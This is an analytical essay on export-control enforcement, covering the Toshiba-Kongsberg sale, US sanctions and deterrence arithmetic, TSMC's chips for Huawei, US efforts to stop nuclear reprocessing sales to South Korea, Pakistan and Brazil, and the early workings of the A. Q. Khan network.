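*The Toshiba Case* (1990), written for the CIA's in-house journal by an analyst who worked on the case, reports that the United States took its early intelligence to the Japanese government in the first half of 1986, and that the government denied the allegations. In December Fred Iklé, an under secretary of defense, brought more complete evidence. Tokyo rejected it, using information from Toshiba. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc* likewise reports that MITI simply believed the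 company after a tip from Moscow. MITI existed mainly to promote exports, so it had little reason to investigate further.

In January 1987 American officials presented evidence against both companies at a CoCom meeting in Paris. Norway began a police investigation in February, but Japan again denied involvement. American newspapers first reported the case in late April. On 30 April Japanese police raided 14 offices and homes connected with Toshiba Machine and seized two roomfuls of evidence, although managers had already burned some of the incriminating files. Japan then admitted the violation. Publicity had led to a police raid within days, after American diplomats had spent about a year presenting intelligence in private without result.

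### The threat from Congress

On 30 June 1987 the Senate rejected, by 78 votes to 19, a proposal by Senator Richard Shelby of Alabama to permanently ban the companies' sales in the United States. It instead adopted an amendment by Senator Jake Garn of Utah to a large trade bill. The amendment would have banned imports from Toshiba, Kongsberg and all their subsidiaries for two to five years, and barred them from federal contracts. The House approved sanctions of its own, and some of its members smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn.

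The Reagan administration opposed mandatory sanctions. The Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987) set out its reasons that September. It argued that Japan and Norway were already tightening their controls, and that governments would have less incentive to cooperate if they expected their companies to be sanctioned anyway. Other countries might also retaliate against American companies. The State Department objected to writing the standards for punishment into law because exporters could study them to learn what they could get away with. It preferred vague standards and the possibility of severe retribution.

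Toshiba hired lobbyists and apologised in full-page newspaper advertisements, but its American customers may have been more persuasive. Companies including IBM, General Electric, AT&T, Hewlett-Packard, Motorola and Xerox lobbied against the ban. Besides hurting Toshiba, the ban would have forced American companies to find other suppliers at short notice. Apple pointed out that Toshiba was the only manufacturer of the printer for its desktop publishing system. Toshiba also employed about 4,000 people in the United States, including 650 in Tennessee and 520 in Texas.

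Toshiba's best legal argument was that it had known nothing about Toshiba Machine's sale. It owned only 50.8 per cent of Toshiba Machine, and an investigation by its American lawyers cleared it in September 1987. In 1989, Wrubel also found no evidence that Toshiba was involved and noted that American law does not normally punish a parent company that was unaware of its subsidiary's conduct.

According to a CIA analyst's account, the agency told the White House and the State Department in August 1987 that it had strong but inconclusive secret evidence against Toshiba Corporation itself. The CIA believed that the parent company had been transferring microelectronics technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. The Defense Intelligence Agency independently reached the same conclusion, but Tokyo denied any wrongdoing. Officials who wanted to avoid sanctions pressed the CIA to revise its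 assessment, while members of Congress who wanted sanctions leaked parts of it. The evidence might have justified further investigation of Toshiba Corporation, but it fell short of the proof a court would require.

### What the 1988 act prohibited

The U.S. Congress passed the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act in August 1988. Its final penalties for the 1981 sale were much narrower than those in the Garn amendment. Wrubel writes that the act incorporated the amendment, but the act did not ban all Toshiba products.

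| Companies | Garn amendment, June 1987 | Act of August 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg Trading | No imports or federal contracts for 2–5 years | No imports or federal contracts for 3 years |
| Toshiba Corporation and Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk | No imports or federal contracts for 2–5 years | No federal contracts for 3 years; imports still allowed |

Toshiba could therefore keep selling televisions and laptops to American shops. According to notes to the U.S. Code's *Section 2410b*, separate defence legislation kept its products out of military stores, except for microwave ovens made in the United States.

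The act also exempted spare parts, routine servicing, components essential to American products, and goods under contracts made before 30 June 1987. Customs officials interpreted the exemption for old contracts generously. In U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Toshiba-Kongsberg Sanctions; Contract or Binding Agreement Exception* (1991), they let a car-parts manufacturer move two Toshiba moulding machines from Canada to Tennessee because it had bought them in 1985.

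The White House's *Executive Order 12661* (1988) put the sanctions into force on 28 December 1988. Norway had already closed Kongsberg Trading by then, so the import ban on its products had no practical effect. The penalties on Toshiba Machine did have an effect, but they began more than seven years after it signed the contracts.

Congress was much harsher about future offences. If a foreign company broke its own country's CoCom rules and gave the Soviet bloc a substantial military advantage, the president would have to ban imports of its products for two to five years. The ban would also cover its parent and affiliates, as Garn had wanted. The president could spare a parent or affiliate only if it had not knowingly broken the rules and its government had an effective export control system at the time of the violation. An effective system meant, among other things, adequate penalties, competent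 licensing officers and trained investigators. This gave large exporters a reason to want their own governments to enforce export controls properly, since an innocent parent company could lose its American market if enforcement at home was weak.

### What Japan and Norway changed

Japan punished the companies before Congress did. On 15 May 1987 it banned Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year. King's College London puts the cost at more than $100 million, or about 12 per cent of the company's exports. Japan also barred C. Itoh from selling machine tools to the bloc for three months and sent Wako Koeki a warning letter. The president of Toshiba Machine resigned on 15 May. The chairman and the president of Toshiba Corporation resigned on 1 July, the day after the Senate vote, although the chairman denied that the vote was the reason.

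Police arrested two senior Toshiba Machine officials in May, and their trial began in September. In March 1988 a Tokyo court gave them suspended prison sentences and fined the company 2 million yen, or about $16,000, which was less than 0.1 percent of the contract's $17.4 million value.

The changes to Japan's law were more substantial. In 1969 a Tokyo court had ruled that MITI could restrict exports only for economic reasons, after the ministry stopped 19 items from going to an exhibition in China. MITI went on applying CoCom's rules anyway, and exporters rarely challenged it. On 4 September 1987 parliament passed amendments that allowed the government to restrict exports for the sake of international peace and security. The amendments also raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five, and the maximum ban on exporting from one year to three. The Nomos Corporation, a Washington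 consultancy, notes that the maximum fine rose from three times the value of the goods to five, and that attempted violations became a crime.

MITI increased its export control staff from 40 to 103 within about a year and set up a council of senior officials to examine the most sensitive applications every week. It also asked exporters to establish internal compliance programmes. Nearly 2,200 companies did so, and within about three years MITI had approved almost 700 of the programmes. The ministry recommended Toshiba Corporation's programme to other companies as the model.

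Japan's export controls still had some weaknesses. MITI decided which cases to show to the Foreign Ministry, and it consulted the defence agency only a few times a month. American officials wanted the security agencies to have enough power to oppose MITI. Japan also still gave up control of its goods once they left the country, partly because it objected to extraterritorial laws in principle.

Norway had fewer resources, with only six officials overseeing its export licences. According to an Office of Management and Budget chronology, police charged Kongsberg Trading's sales manager on 28 April 1987, and the government announced the next day that it was closing the company. It also replaced the parent company's chief executive and ended the parent's trade with the Warsaw Pact. But a two-year time limit on export control prosecutions expired on 4 June, before prosecutors could charge any of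 the other seven people under investigation with breaking those rules. Norway then proposed a ten-year time limit, prison sentences of up to five years, and controls on services and goods in transit. It also planned to hire four more licensing officers.

Kongsberg sold almost nothing to American consumers, so the threat of an import ban gave Washington little influence over it. But Kongsberg was supplying Penguin missiles to the US Navy, and members of Congress proposed cancelling the purchases. If Kongsberg had lost that contract, it could also have lost sales in Australia, Canada and Spain.

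By March 1988 Japanese exports to the Soviet Union had fallen by about 20 per cent, and Japanese firms had sold it hardly any machinery in the second half of 1987, an official of a semi-governmental trade association told The Christian Science Monitor. Stricter controls were only part of the cause, because low oil prices had also left the Soviets with less foreign currency. Some of the lost sales would have been harmless. A trade official from Eastern Europe complained that Japanese companies were so frightened that they avoided any contact with businesspeople from socialist countries.

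The same Japanese official explained why companies had become so careful. Trade with the United States made up about 38 per cent of Japan's total, and trade with the Soviet Union 1.3 per cent, so companies worried more about the American reaction than about Soviet submarines. This suggests that they became careful largely because they feared losing the American market, even though Congress eventually imposed a far milder penalty. The administration was probably right that Japan had begun to cooperate before Congress imposed any sanctions, but its argument leaves out the possibility that Japan moved so quickly because sanctions were pending.

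### The damage to the US Navy

Estimates of the damage ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. One Pentagon official said the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and the United States would have to spend $25–30 billion over 15 to 20 years to make up for it. Senator Jesse Helms told the Senate that NATO could once hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away but could now hear them only from 10 miles.

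Some of the people who made these claims had something to gain. The CIA analyst recalled that many Defense Department officials used and leaked the agency's findings to argue for much more money for submarines and antisubmarine research. Some members of Congress used the case to attack Japan over the trade deficit. The estimates may still be right, but these motives are a reason to check them against the dates.

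Soviet submarines were getting quieter before the Toshiba milling machines arrived. The Victor III, which entered service in the late 1970s, was much quieter than earlier Soviet attack submarines. An American magazine article that Wrubel cites described three newer classes, which NATO called Mike, Sierra and Akula, as 100 times quieter than older Soviet boats, and credited the Soviets with advances of their own. The first Mike and the first Sierra were launched in mid-1983, when the Toshiba machines were at best just being installed. The Soviets could have fitted better propellers later, but much of a submarine's noise comes from its engines, pumps and gears, which a machine for milling propellers would not improve.

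American officials first blamed the nine-axis machines, but later thought that the Soviets had used those for aircraft carriers and the five-axis machines for submarines. If so, the smaller sale did more harm, and its effects could not have begun until about 1984.

The Soviets learned from the Walker spy ring how easily the Americans could track their submarines by propeller noise. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, had sold secrets to the KGB since the late 1960s and recruited family members to help. The spying probably explains why the Soviets wanted the machines so badly, but it also means that they had the knowledge and motivation to make their submarines quieter long before Toshiba Machine helped them. The machines very likely made it easier to produce accurate propellers in quantity, but nobody has shown how much of the noise reduction came from them. The estimates in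 billions of dollars are therefore a poor guide to what Toshiba should have paid.

### Why only two companies

Norwegian police investigating Kongsberg found that French, West German, Italian and British toolmakers had made similar sales to the Soviet Union. Congress punished none of them. Japanese officials and businesspeople complained that Washington was singling out Japan because of a wider trade dispute.

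In the Toshiba case, the United States also had an informant, CIA intelligence and eventually confessions from two governments. The French government had been less forthcoming in an earlier case. In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, applied to sell the Soviets ten metal-forming presses, and Washington agreed because a French company offered similar ones. Investigators then learned that the French company had already sold some without asking CoCom. France never admitted the sales, and CoCom rejected the American application on the grounds that nobody else was supplying such presses.

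According to Wrubel, the United States had usually overlooked its allies' evasions because it feared that pressure would destroy CoCom. It could more easily make an exception for Toshiba, which had a famous brand, large American sales and a home country with a big trade surplus. A ban on a French or Italian toolmaker with few American customers would have attracted less attention and hurt the company less.

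But choosing the target in this way weakened the deterrent for other firms. A West German toolmaker could reasonably conclude that selling to the Soviets was dangerous for companies with well-known products in American shops and fairly safe for others. The Japanese complaint therefore has some merit, even though Toshiba Machine was plainly guilty.

### When would the sale stop paying?

A simple calculation shows why the threat to Toshiba was so powerful. Suppose a company earns a profit *G* from an illegal sale and loses *L* if a government punishes it. If the probability of punishment is *p*, the average loss is *p × L*. The sale stops paying when *p × L* equals *G*, or when *p = G / L*.

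The profit on the nine-axis contract is unknown. If Toshiba Machine made 20 per cent, which is only an assumption, its profit was about $3.5 million. Wrubel cites two figures for Toshiba's annual American sales, $2.3 billion and $4 billion. At the lower figure, a two-year ban would have eliminated $4.6 billion in sales. Assuming a 5 per cent margin on ordinary goods, the lost profit would have been $230 million. Dividing $3.5 million by $230 million gives about 1.5 per cent, so the sale would have had an expected loss if the chance of such a ban was higher than that.

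The table applies the same method and the same assumed margins to a range of penalties.

| Penalty | Loss to the company | Probability at which the sale stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year ban on all Toshiba's American sales | $575 million | 0.6% |
| Two-year ban on all Toshiba's American sales | $230 million | 1.5% |
| Maximum Japanese fine after September 1987 | $87 million | 4% |
| Maximum Japanese fine before September 1987 | $52 million | 7% |
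| Japan's one-year ban on Toshiba Machine's trade with the Soviet bloc | $5 million | 70% |
| The fine that the Tokyo court imposed | $16,000 | Never |

The results depend on the assumed profit margins. If the contract earned 40 per cent, the break-even probabilities would double. If Toshiba Machine would have earned 20 per cent instead of 5 on its lost sales to the Soviet bloc, the break-even probability for Japan's trade ban would be 17 per cent. A company that discounts future money at 10 per cent a year would also count a loss seven years after the sale at only about half its value, which would raise the 1.5 per cent break-even probability to about 3 per cent. Even with large changes in these assumptions, a total ban on American sales would be a far stronger deterrent than the penalties Japan actually applied.

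The calculation wrongly treats Toshiba as a single decision-maker. The managers of Toshiba Machine won the contract, but a ban would mostly have hurt people who sold televisions and computers for the parent company. In 1981 the managers had no reason to expect such a ban, because Congress had never imposed one for breaking CoCom's rules. The threat could deter similar sales only later, once parent companies had learned to supervise their subsidiaries. Toshiba's compliance programme and the thousands of others in Japan were therefore an important result of the case.

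The relevant probability is also the chance of being punished, and the case of the European toolmakers showed that this is smaller than the chance of being discovered.

### TSMC and Huawei

A more recent case involves the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. The Chinese chip designer Sophgo later ordered chips from TSMC, and one of Sophgo's designs turned out to match a chip in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo in October 2024. The research firm TechInsights also found TSMC-made silicon in samples of the newer Ascend 910C, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

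In a December 2025 statement, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, referred to nearly three million chips that TSMC had made for a Huawei shell company. He commended the Commerce Department for "holding TSMC accountable" but didn't mention a fine (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2025).

In April 2025, two people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that TSMC might have to pay a fine of $1 billion or more (Cao, 2025, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*). American rules allow penalties of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, but the Commerce Department had taken no official action against TSMC at that point, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*. No fine has become public since, and BIS's penalties for 2025 totaled about $324 million, which rules out a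 billion-dollar fine that year.

Unlike the Toshiba Machine managers, TSMC may not have known who its real customer was. In that case, a penalty would mainly make chipmakers check their customers more carefully. If TSMC earned 40 per cent on the chips, again an assumption, and faced the maximum fine, taking such an order without checking would stop being profitable once the chance of punishment reached 20 per cent.

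Actual fines have been well below the maximum. Seagate's $300 million penalty was about 27 per cent of its $1.1 billion in sales to Huawei. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for $72 million of sales to Huawei (Morales 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*). If fines were half the value of the sales, as Bosch's was, a company with a 40 per cent margin would expect to lose money only if its chance of being punished was above 80 per cent. At Seagate's rate, it would still profit even if punishment was certain.

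Washington threatened Toshiba with the loss of the American market, but it would find it very hard to threaten TSMC in the same way. Apple could have found another printer, but Nvidia and other American chip designers have no comparable alternative to TSMC for most of their advanced processors. News of the possible fine also broke during a trade dispute between the United States and Taiwan. President Trump had just announced a 32 per cent tariff on Taiwanese imports, according to the South China Morning Post's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine*.

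TSMC's supply to Huawei seems to have shrunk. The research group Epoch AI expects Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 950, to depend much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC than the 910C did. In June 2025, Taiwan also began requiring its own licences for exports to Huawei and SMIC.

In January 2025, before the United States had settled the case, the Biden administration told contract chipmakers to presume that any advanced chip needs an export licence unless they carry out certain checks. The rule shifts some of the work of detecting front companies from governments to manufacturers. Senator Elizabeth Warren described these checks as key oversight in a July 2026 letter that the Senate Banking Committee published.

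It is less clear how firmly the government will enforce the rule. Soon after President Trump took office, his administration said it did not plan to enforce another Biden-era chip regulation that the rule refers to, the journalist Alexandra Alper reported. In June 2026 two senators asked the administration to stop TSMC and other manufacturers from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, according to the Taipei Times article *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). That summer Moolenaar asked BIS to confirm that the January 2025 rule was still in force.

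## Persuading governments to cancel nuclear sales

Toshiba Machine had broken Japanese law, so the Japanese government had grounds to punish the company once it accepted the evidence. The United States faced a harder problem in the 1970s, when France and West Germany approved the sale of plants that could produce material for nuclear weapons. No company had lied on a licence application, so American diplomats had to change ministers' minds. They could protest in private, threaten to withhold something the buyer or seller wanted, or offer something better.

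Most of the arguments were about reprocessing plants. A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which stays in the used fuel along with intensely radioactive waste. A reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and separates out the plutonium, which the owner can then use in new reactor fuel or in a bomb. Inspectors can check where the plutonium goes, but a government that expelled them would still have the plant.

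### South Korea, 1975–76

President Park Chung-hee started a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) traces the American response through declassified cables. On 12 April 1975 South Korea signed a contract with a French company, Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles, for a small reprocessing plant. American officials calculated that the plant could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted work, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki.

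South Korea had a respectable legal case for buying the French plant. It ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty that spring, and in September the International Atomic Energy Agency approved an inspection agreement for the plant. Japan was buying a much larger plant from France and had not yet ratified the treaty. When the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked Seoul in August to cancel, Korean ministers asked why Washington was singling them out. Sneider later replied that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the armed border with North Korea. *Korean Reprocessing* (Habib and Lord, 1975), a memorandum to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, recorded one bureau's doubts about how far the United States could legitimately press a treaty member to give up a small plant with a plausible peaceful use.

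Washington's main threat was to withhold $249 million in credits that South Korea wanted for its second American reactor from the Export-Import Bank, a US agency that helps foreigners buy American goods. The threat was credible because congressional committees had warned that they would probably refuse the credits unless Seoul cancelled the French plant. The Americans also offered to support a reprocessing plant that several East Asian countries would share, but the offer was weak because Japan's interest had cooled. Kissinger privately called the idea of multinational plants a "fraud" during similar talks with Iran, according to *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012).

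Seoul refused in September and again on 23 October. Habib and Lord suspected that the Koreans were partly bluffing and that they expected the Americans to back down. The two men recommended more pressure but no threats to the political and security relationship. Sneider was only to stress that cancelling the plant was important to that relationship. American troops still guarded South Korea's border, so Park could infer that refusing might put their protection at risk.

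In December Seoul began asking exactly how much nuclear help it would get in return. In his reply, the State Department's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975), Kissinger told Sneider to get a promise to cancel before discussing details, because the Koreans might collect American commitments while only postponing the plant. If they cancelled, the United States would explore building a reactor fuel factory in South Korea. Kissinger also told Sneider not to try to push French firms out of the rest of the Korean nuclear market, because France was cooperating.

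French cooperation mattered a great deal. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French nuclear official, had told the Americans that there was little money in reprocessing sales and that France would not object to a cancellation if Saint-Gobain recovered its costs. Choi and Lee (2024) show in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* that President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted American help with missiles and computers. He couldn't openly cancel the contract on American orders, because the Gaullists in his government saw nuclear exports as a matter of national independence. So he withheld final approval and asked President Ford to get the Koreans to cancel. In December Saint-Gobain told a Korean official that Giscard was holding up the project.

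Canada was meanwhile selling South Korea a reactor, and the agreement had to be signed by 26 January 1976. On 14 January the Korean deputy prime minister told Sneider that his government had come a "long way" towards cancelling the reprocessing plant, but worried that Canada would refuse to sign if Seoul had not cancelled by the deadline. Sneider denied that Washington was behind the Canadian position, in a report that the State Department (1976) forwarded to Ottawa. South Korea cancelled the plant later that month. Kissinger and the Canadian foreign minister agreed that they had delivered a "knockout blow", according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

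Choi and Lee conclude that Seoul gave up when it saw that France would not deliver. The American loan threat, the French delay and the Canadian deadline all reached a critical point within a few weeks, so it is hard to say which mattered most. But the loan threat had failed for months while the Koreans thought they could turn to other suppliers. The plant was also losing its purpose, because the United States and Canada had each secured a veto over reprocessing fuel from the reactors they supplied, so there was little it could lawfully process.

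### Pakistan, 1976–78

Pakistan was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and hosted no American troops that Washington could withdraw, and India had just tested a nuclear device. In February 1976 an American under secretary asked Pakistan's ambassador to reconsider buying a reprocessing plant from France and a heavy-water plant from West Germany, as the State Department's *Approach to Pakistan Concerning Sensitive Nuclear Facilities* (1976) records. Kissinger also wrote to the French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, who replied on 16 March that the sale was in keeping with the principles the main suppliers had worked out in London the year before, and that he saw no reason not to sign that week (the State Department's *Telegram 59655 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1976)). Under those principles, suppliers were to exercise restraint but could still make such sales,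 so France could cite them in its defence.

The United States then offered Pakistan A-7 attack aircraft if it gave up the plant, and Congress passed laws in 1976 and 1977 restricting aid to countries that imported reprocessing equipment. Neither the offer nor the laws persuaded the prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, or General Zia-ul-Haq, who overthrew him in July 1977.

In December 1976 France decided to stop selling reprocessing plants, though The Press' *French nuclear decision* (1976) reported that the decision would apparently not affect the Pakistani contract. France also guaranteed fuel to buyers of its reactors to give them less reason to want such plants. By early 1977 it was willing to cancel the Pakistani contract, but Pakistan was unlikely to agree before its election on 7 March, according to a British brief summarised in *Pages 56-59 from FCO 66927* (2023).

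France finally withdrew in 1978. Washington wanted a public announcement, but French officials refused because they feared a row at home (US Embassy Vienna's *Smith-Jacomet Meeting* (1978)). Dawn's *US lobbied to stop Pakistan nuclear drive* reports that Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, advised keeping a "low profile" because Giscard would be badly embarrassed if he seemed to have yielded to the Americans. French engineers were still working at the Chashma site in November and telling Paris what they saw.

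The cancellation stopped the plant at Chashma. Pakistan secretly tried to buy the technology to finish it, according to the Wilson Center, but the National Security Archive cites an assessment that the plant remained an "empty shell" for decades. The pressure also caused resentment. Zia said relations with the United States were at their "lowest ebb", and American officials were soon looking for ways to repair them. Meanwhile, Pakistan was already buying centrifuge parts, which offered another route to a bomb.

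### West Germany and Brazil

On 27 June 1975 West Germany agreed to provide Brazil with a complete nuclear fuel cycle, including power reactors and plants for enriching uranium and reprocessing used fuel. The United States had asked West Germany in March to delay until the supplier countries could agree on a common policy. The West German ambassador replied that his government had got the best terms it could and was pessimistic about a common policy, according to the State Department's *West German Nuclear Exports to Brazil*.

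West Germany had far more at stake than France. Gall (1976) reported that five banks were lending $1 billion for the first two power plants alone, and quoted a German weekly's view that DM 15 billion of public spending on nuclear research would finally pay off. *From Bonn with Love*, a history of the agreement, finds that Bonn also wanted to strengthen the governing coalition and create a market for its jet-nozzle process, an enrichment method not yet proven commercially.

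Brazil had little reason to give way either. The CIA judged that Brazil almost certainly would not yield to incentives, diplomatic pressure or minor economic sanctions. Many Brazilians thought the Americans were simply angry about losing a lucrative contract, according to the US Embassy in Brazil's *Telegram 5292 From the Embassy in Brazil to the Department of State*. The suspicion was natural, since the American company Westinghouse was building Brazil's first power reactor. In South Korea, Kissinger could avoid this charge by letting the French keep their other nuclear business.

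The Wilson Center credits American pressure with removing centrifuge technology from the agreement with Brazil and adding stronger inspections, although the Dutch, who shared the technology with West Germany, also objected. Brazil agreed to accept inspectors at any plant it built in the next 20 years that copied the German processes.

President Carter tried again to stop the sensitive parts of the deal. His vice-president, Walter Mondale, raised it with Chancellor Helmut Schmidt in January 1977, and the Soviet Union was also pressing Bonn. In April West Germany decided to issue the export licences anyway. West Germany depended on American troops at least as much as South Korea did, but Washington could hardly threaten to remove them without weakening NATO. Brazil eventually ran short of money, completed only one of the eight planned reactors and never built the reprocessing plant. Washington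 therefore avoided the result it had feared, but its diplomacy contributed little to this.

### China's ring magnets

In February 1996, American newspapers reported that Chinese state companies had sold Pakistan 5,000 ring magnets the year before, Pressler (1996) told the Senate in *Chinese Nuclear Exports to Pakistan*. The magnets, worth about $70,000, reduce friction in a centrifuge by holding the top of its rotor in place without touching it.

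The magnet sale triggered an American law requiring the secretary of state to notify the Export-Import Bank if a country helped another develop nuclear weapons. According to the Hoover Institution, State Department official Robert Einhorn called the bank to alert it. China stood to lose financing worth thousands of times as much as the magnets. But the bank's loans pay for American goods, so American exporters would also have lost business, which gave the Clinton administration good reason to seek a settlement.

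After four months of often bitter talks, China promised in May 1996 not to assist nuclear facilities that were closed to international inspectors. The Los Angeles Times article *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions* compared the arrangement to a consent decree, a legal settlement in which the accused admits nothing but promises to behave differently. The administration accepted that senior Chinese officials had not known about the sale and imposed no sanctions. In late June, Clinton's (1996) *Memorandum on Determination Under Section 2(b)(2)(D) of the Export-Import Bank Act* approved a loan to China of about $260 million for a coal-fired power station.

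Pakistan kept the magnets. The pledge gave Washington a clear promise to cite in later disputes, but it is weaker as evidence that China changed its behaviour. After China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, members of Congress still complained that it was not applying the group's full inspection requirements to its projects in Pakistan (Eurasia Review's *China's Nuclear Technology Sales To Pakistan*).

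### Protests over centrifuge parts

Washington had been trying to stop sales of centrifuge parts to Pakistan since the late 1970s. One of the first disputes was over inverters, which change the frequency of an electric current. Centrifuges need them because mains current alternates only 50 or 60 times a second, too slowly to drive a rotor directly. Textile mills also use inverters, so an order for them would not necessarily look suspicious.

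In 1978 Britain learned that Pakistan had ordered inverters from a British company. According to *Page 121 from FCO 372113* (2023), Britain decided to control exports of all inverters suitable for centrifuges, and officials hoped that a general rule would offend Pakistan less than a refusal aimed at it alone. Britain and the United States then asked other possible suppliers to do the same, so that Pakistan could not place the order elsewhere. *Pages 13-15 from FCO 37 /2114* (2023) describes the replies as generally encouraging. But each government had to change its own rules, and Pakistan could keep buying in the meantime.

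Switzerland was less helpful. In 1979 a Swiss official explained that his government had no legal basis for stopping a company called VAT from selling valves to Pakistan. Swiss regulations followed the Nuclear Suppliers Group's "trigger list" of items whose export triggers a demand for inspections. According to *Page 18 from FCO 96949* (2023), he explained that the list covered complete centrifuge assemblies but not their parts. Another Swiss company, CORA Engineering, had delivered an entire installation for feeding uranium gas into Pakistan's enrichment plant. In its protest, the State Department stressed that CORA had supplied equipment specially designed for that plant. This was a sensible response to the Swiss objection, because a supplier could not pass off such equipment as ordinary industrial goods, but it did not apply to standard valves.

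The United States drew up a list of additional centrifuge items to control and sent it to Britain for comment. But every valve or inverter on the list would mean paperwork for ordinary customers. In August 1979 Douglas Hurd, a British Foreign Office minister, wrote that controls should be kept to a minimum for the sake of the economy, and that officials must consider whether buyers could find the goods elsewhere (*Pages 35-36 from FCO 96959* (2023)). If every supplier reasoned this way, each would wait for another to impose controls first.

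Protests did work when the Americans knew about a particular order in time. According to a report by the US arms control agency in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, American information enabled France to stop the company Calorstat from shipping 9,000 of the 10,000 bellows that Pakistan had ordered. Bellows are flexible joints that let a long rotor bend slightly as it speeds up. West Germany tightened its controls on inverters during 1979, and Norway refused to sell equipment for making zirconium parts, which reactors use. The agency had an interest in showing results, but these specific shipments and decisions are better evidence than general assurances.

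The Carter administration recognised that suppliers' export controls could not disrupt Pakistan's secret purchases enough to stop its nuclear programme, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb*. Officials hoped at least to delay the programme and make it more expensive. Washington also cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, the United States needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army, and it resumed aid in 1981.

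### Why some sales stopped

| Sale | Buyer's dependence on US protection | Supplier's commercial stake | Visibility | Shared rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French plant for South Korea | Very high | Small | High | Inspections required; sale allowed | Buyer cancelled, 1976 |
| French plant for Pakistan | Limited | Modest | High | Restraint urged; sale allowed | Supplier withdrew, 1978 |
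| West German plants for Brazil | Low | Very large | High | None when signed | Went ahead with tighter terms |
| Chinese ring magnets for Pakistan | Limited | Tiny | Low | Disputed | Delivered; pledge followed |
| European centrifuge parts for Pakistan | Limited | Small for the country, larger for the firm | Low | Parts mostly unlisted | Some orders stopped |

Cleary argues that the buyer's relationship with Washington has usually mattered most. A country is most likely to give up such technology if its leaders consider the relationship vital and believe the technology would endanger it. South Korea's case and Brazil's refusal both fit this well. But Pakistan never agreed to give up its plant, and lost it because France decided not to supply it. The supplier's commercial stake therefore seems at least as important. France could accept losing a reprocessing contract if it kept its reactor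 sales and got American technology, whereas Washington had nothing comparable to offer West Germany in place of its Brazilian contracts. Because there are so few cases and several of these conditions changed together, the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

Shared rules gave Washington only limited help. South Korea and France defended their contracts by citing rules they had followed, and Switzerland cited a gap in the list of controlled items to explain why it could not act. Rules helped most when they named the item and required the supplier to refuse the sale.

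The visibility of reprocessing plant sales gave diplomats time to stop them. A plant needs a contract between known parties, an inspection agreement and years of construction. American diplomats had nine months after the Korean contract to get it cancelled, and more than two years in the Pakistani case. A crate of magnets or bellows could reach Pakistan before American officials knew about the sale.

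## How the Khan network used Dubai and Malaysia

American diplomats could stop a shipment of centrifuge parts if they knew what it was, who had ordered it and which government to call. A. Q. Khan's network spread that information across several countries. In 2003 a Malaysian factory was making machine parts from aluminium tubes and sending them to Dubai, where Khan's associates repacked them for Libya. A Malaysian customs officer who opened a crate would have seen metal parts bound for a busy commercial port, and an officer in Dubai would have seen boxes passing through. The paperwork did not mention a centrifuge, so neither officer had to approve the sale of one to Libya.

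### From buying to selling

Khan first learned to get around export controls as a buyer. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German enrichment company, and translated secret centrifuge designs. Breivik and Toft think he took designs and a list of about 100 suppliers when he left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 (*The A. Q. Khan network*, 2007, a study for Norway's defence research establishment). Two Dutch companies sold Pakistan 6,200 unfinished rotor tubes of maraging steel, an exceptionally strong alloy. The Dutch government asked them not to, but it had no specific ban to enforce.

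In the mid-1980s Khan began ordering about twice as many components as Pakistan needed, which reportedly puzzled Western intelligence agencies. In hindsight, he was probably building up stock to sell. Pakistan was also replacing its P1 centrifuges, which had aluminium rotors, with P2s, which had maraging steel rotors, spun faster and enriched more uranium. This left Khan with used P1s to get rid of.

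Iran became Khan's first major customer in 1987, according to Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*. It first received designs and samples. In 1994 or 1995, B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, shipped Iran two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan. According to Tahir's account in the Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004), Iran paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases to Khan's guest apartment in Dubai. The Iranians were unhappy that they had paid full price for old machines contaminated with uranium. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that the 500 or so P1 centrifuges Iran received in the mid-1990s could have produced only about a quarter of the enriched uranium needed for one bomb each year.

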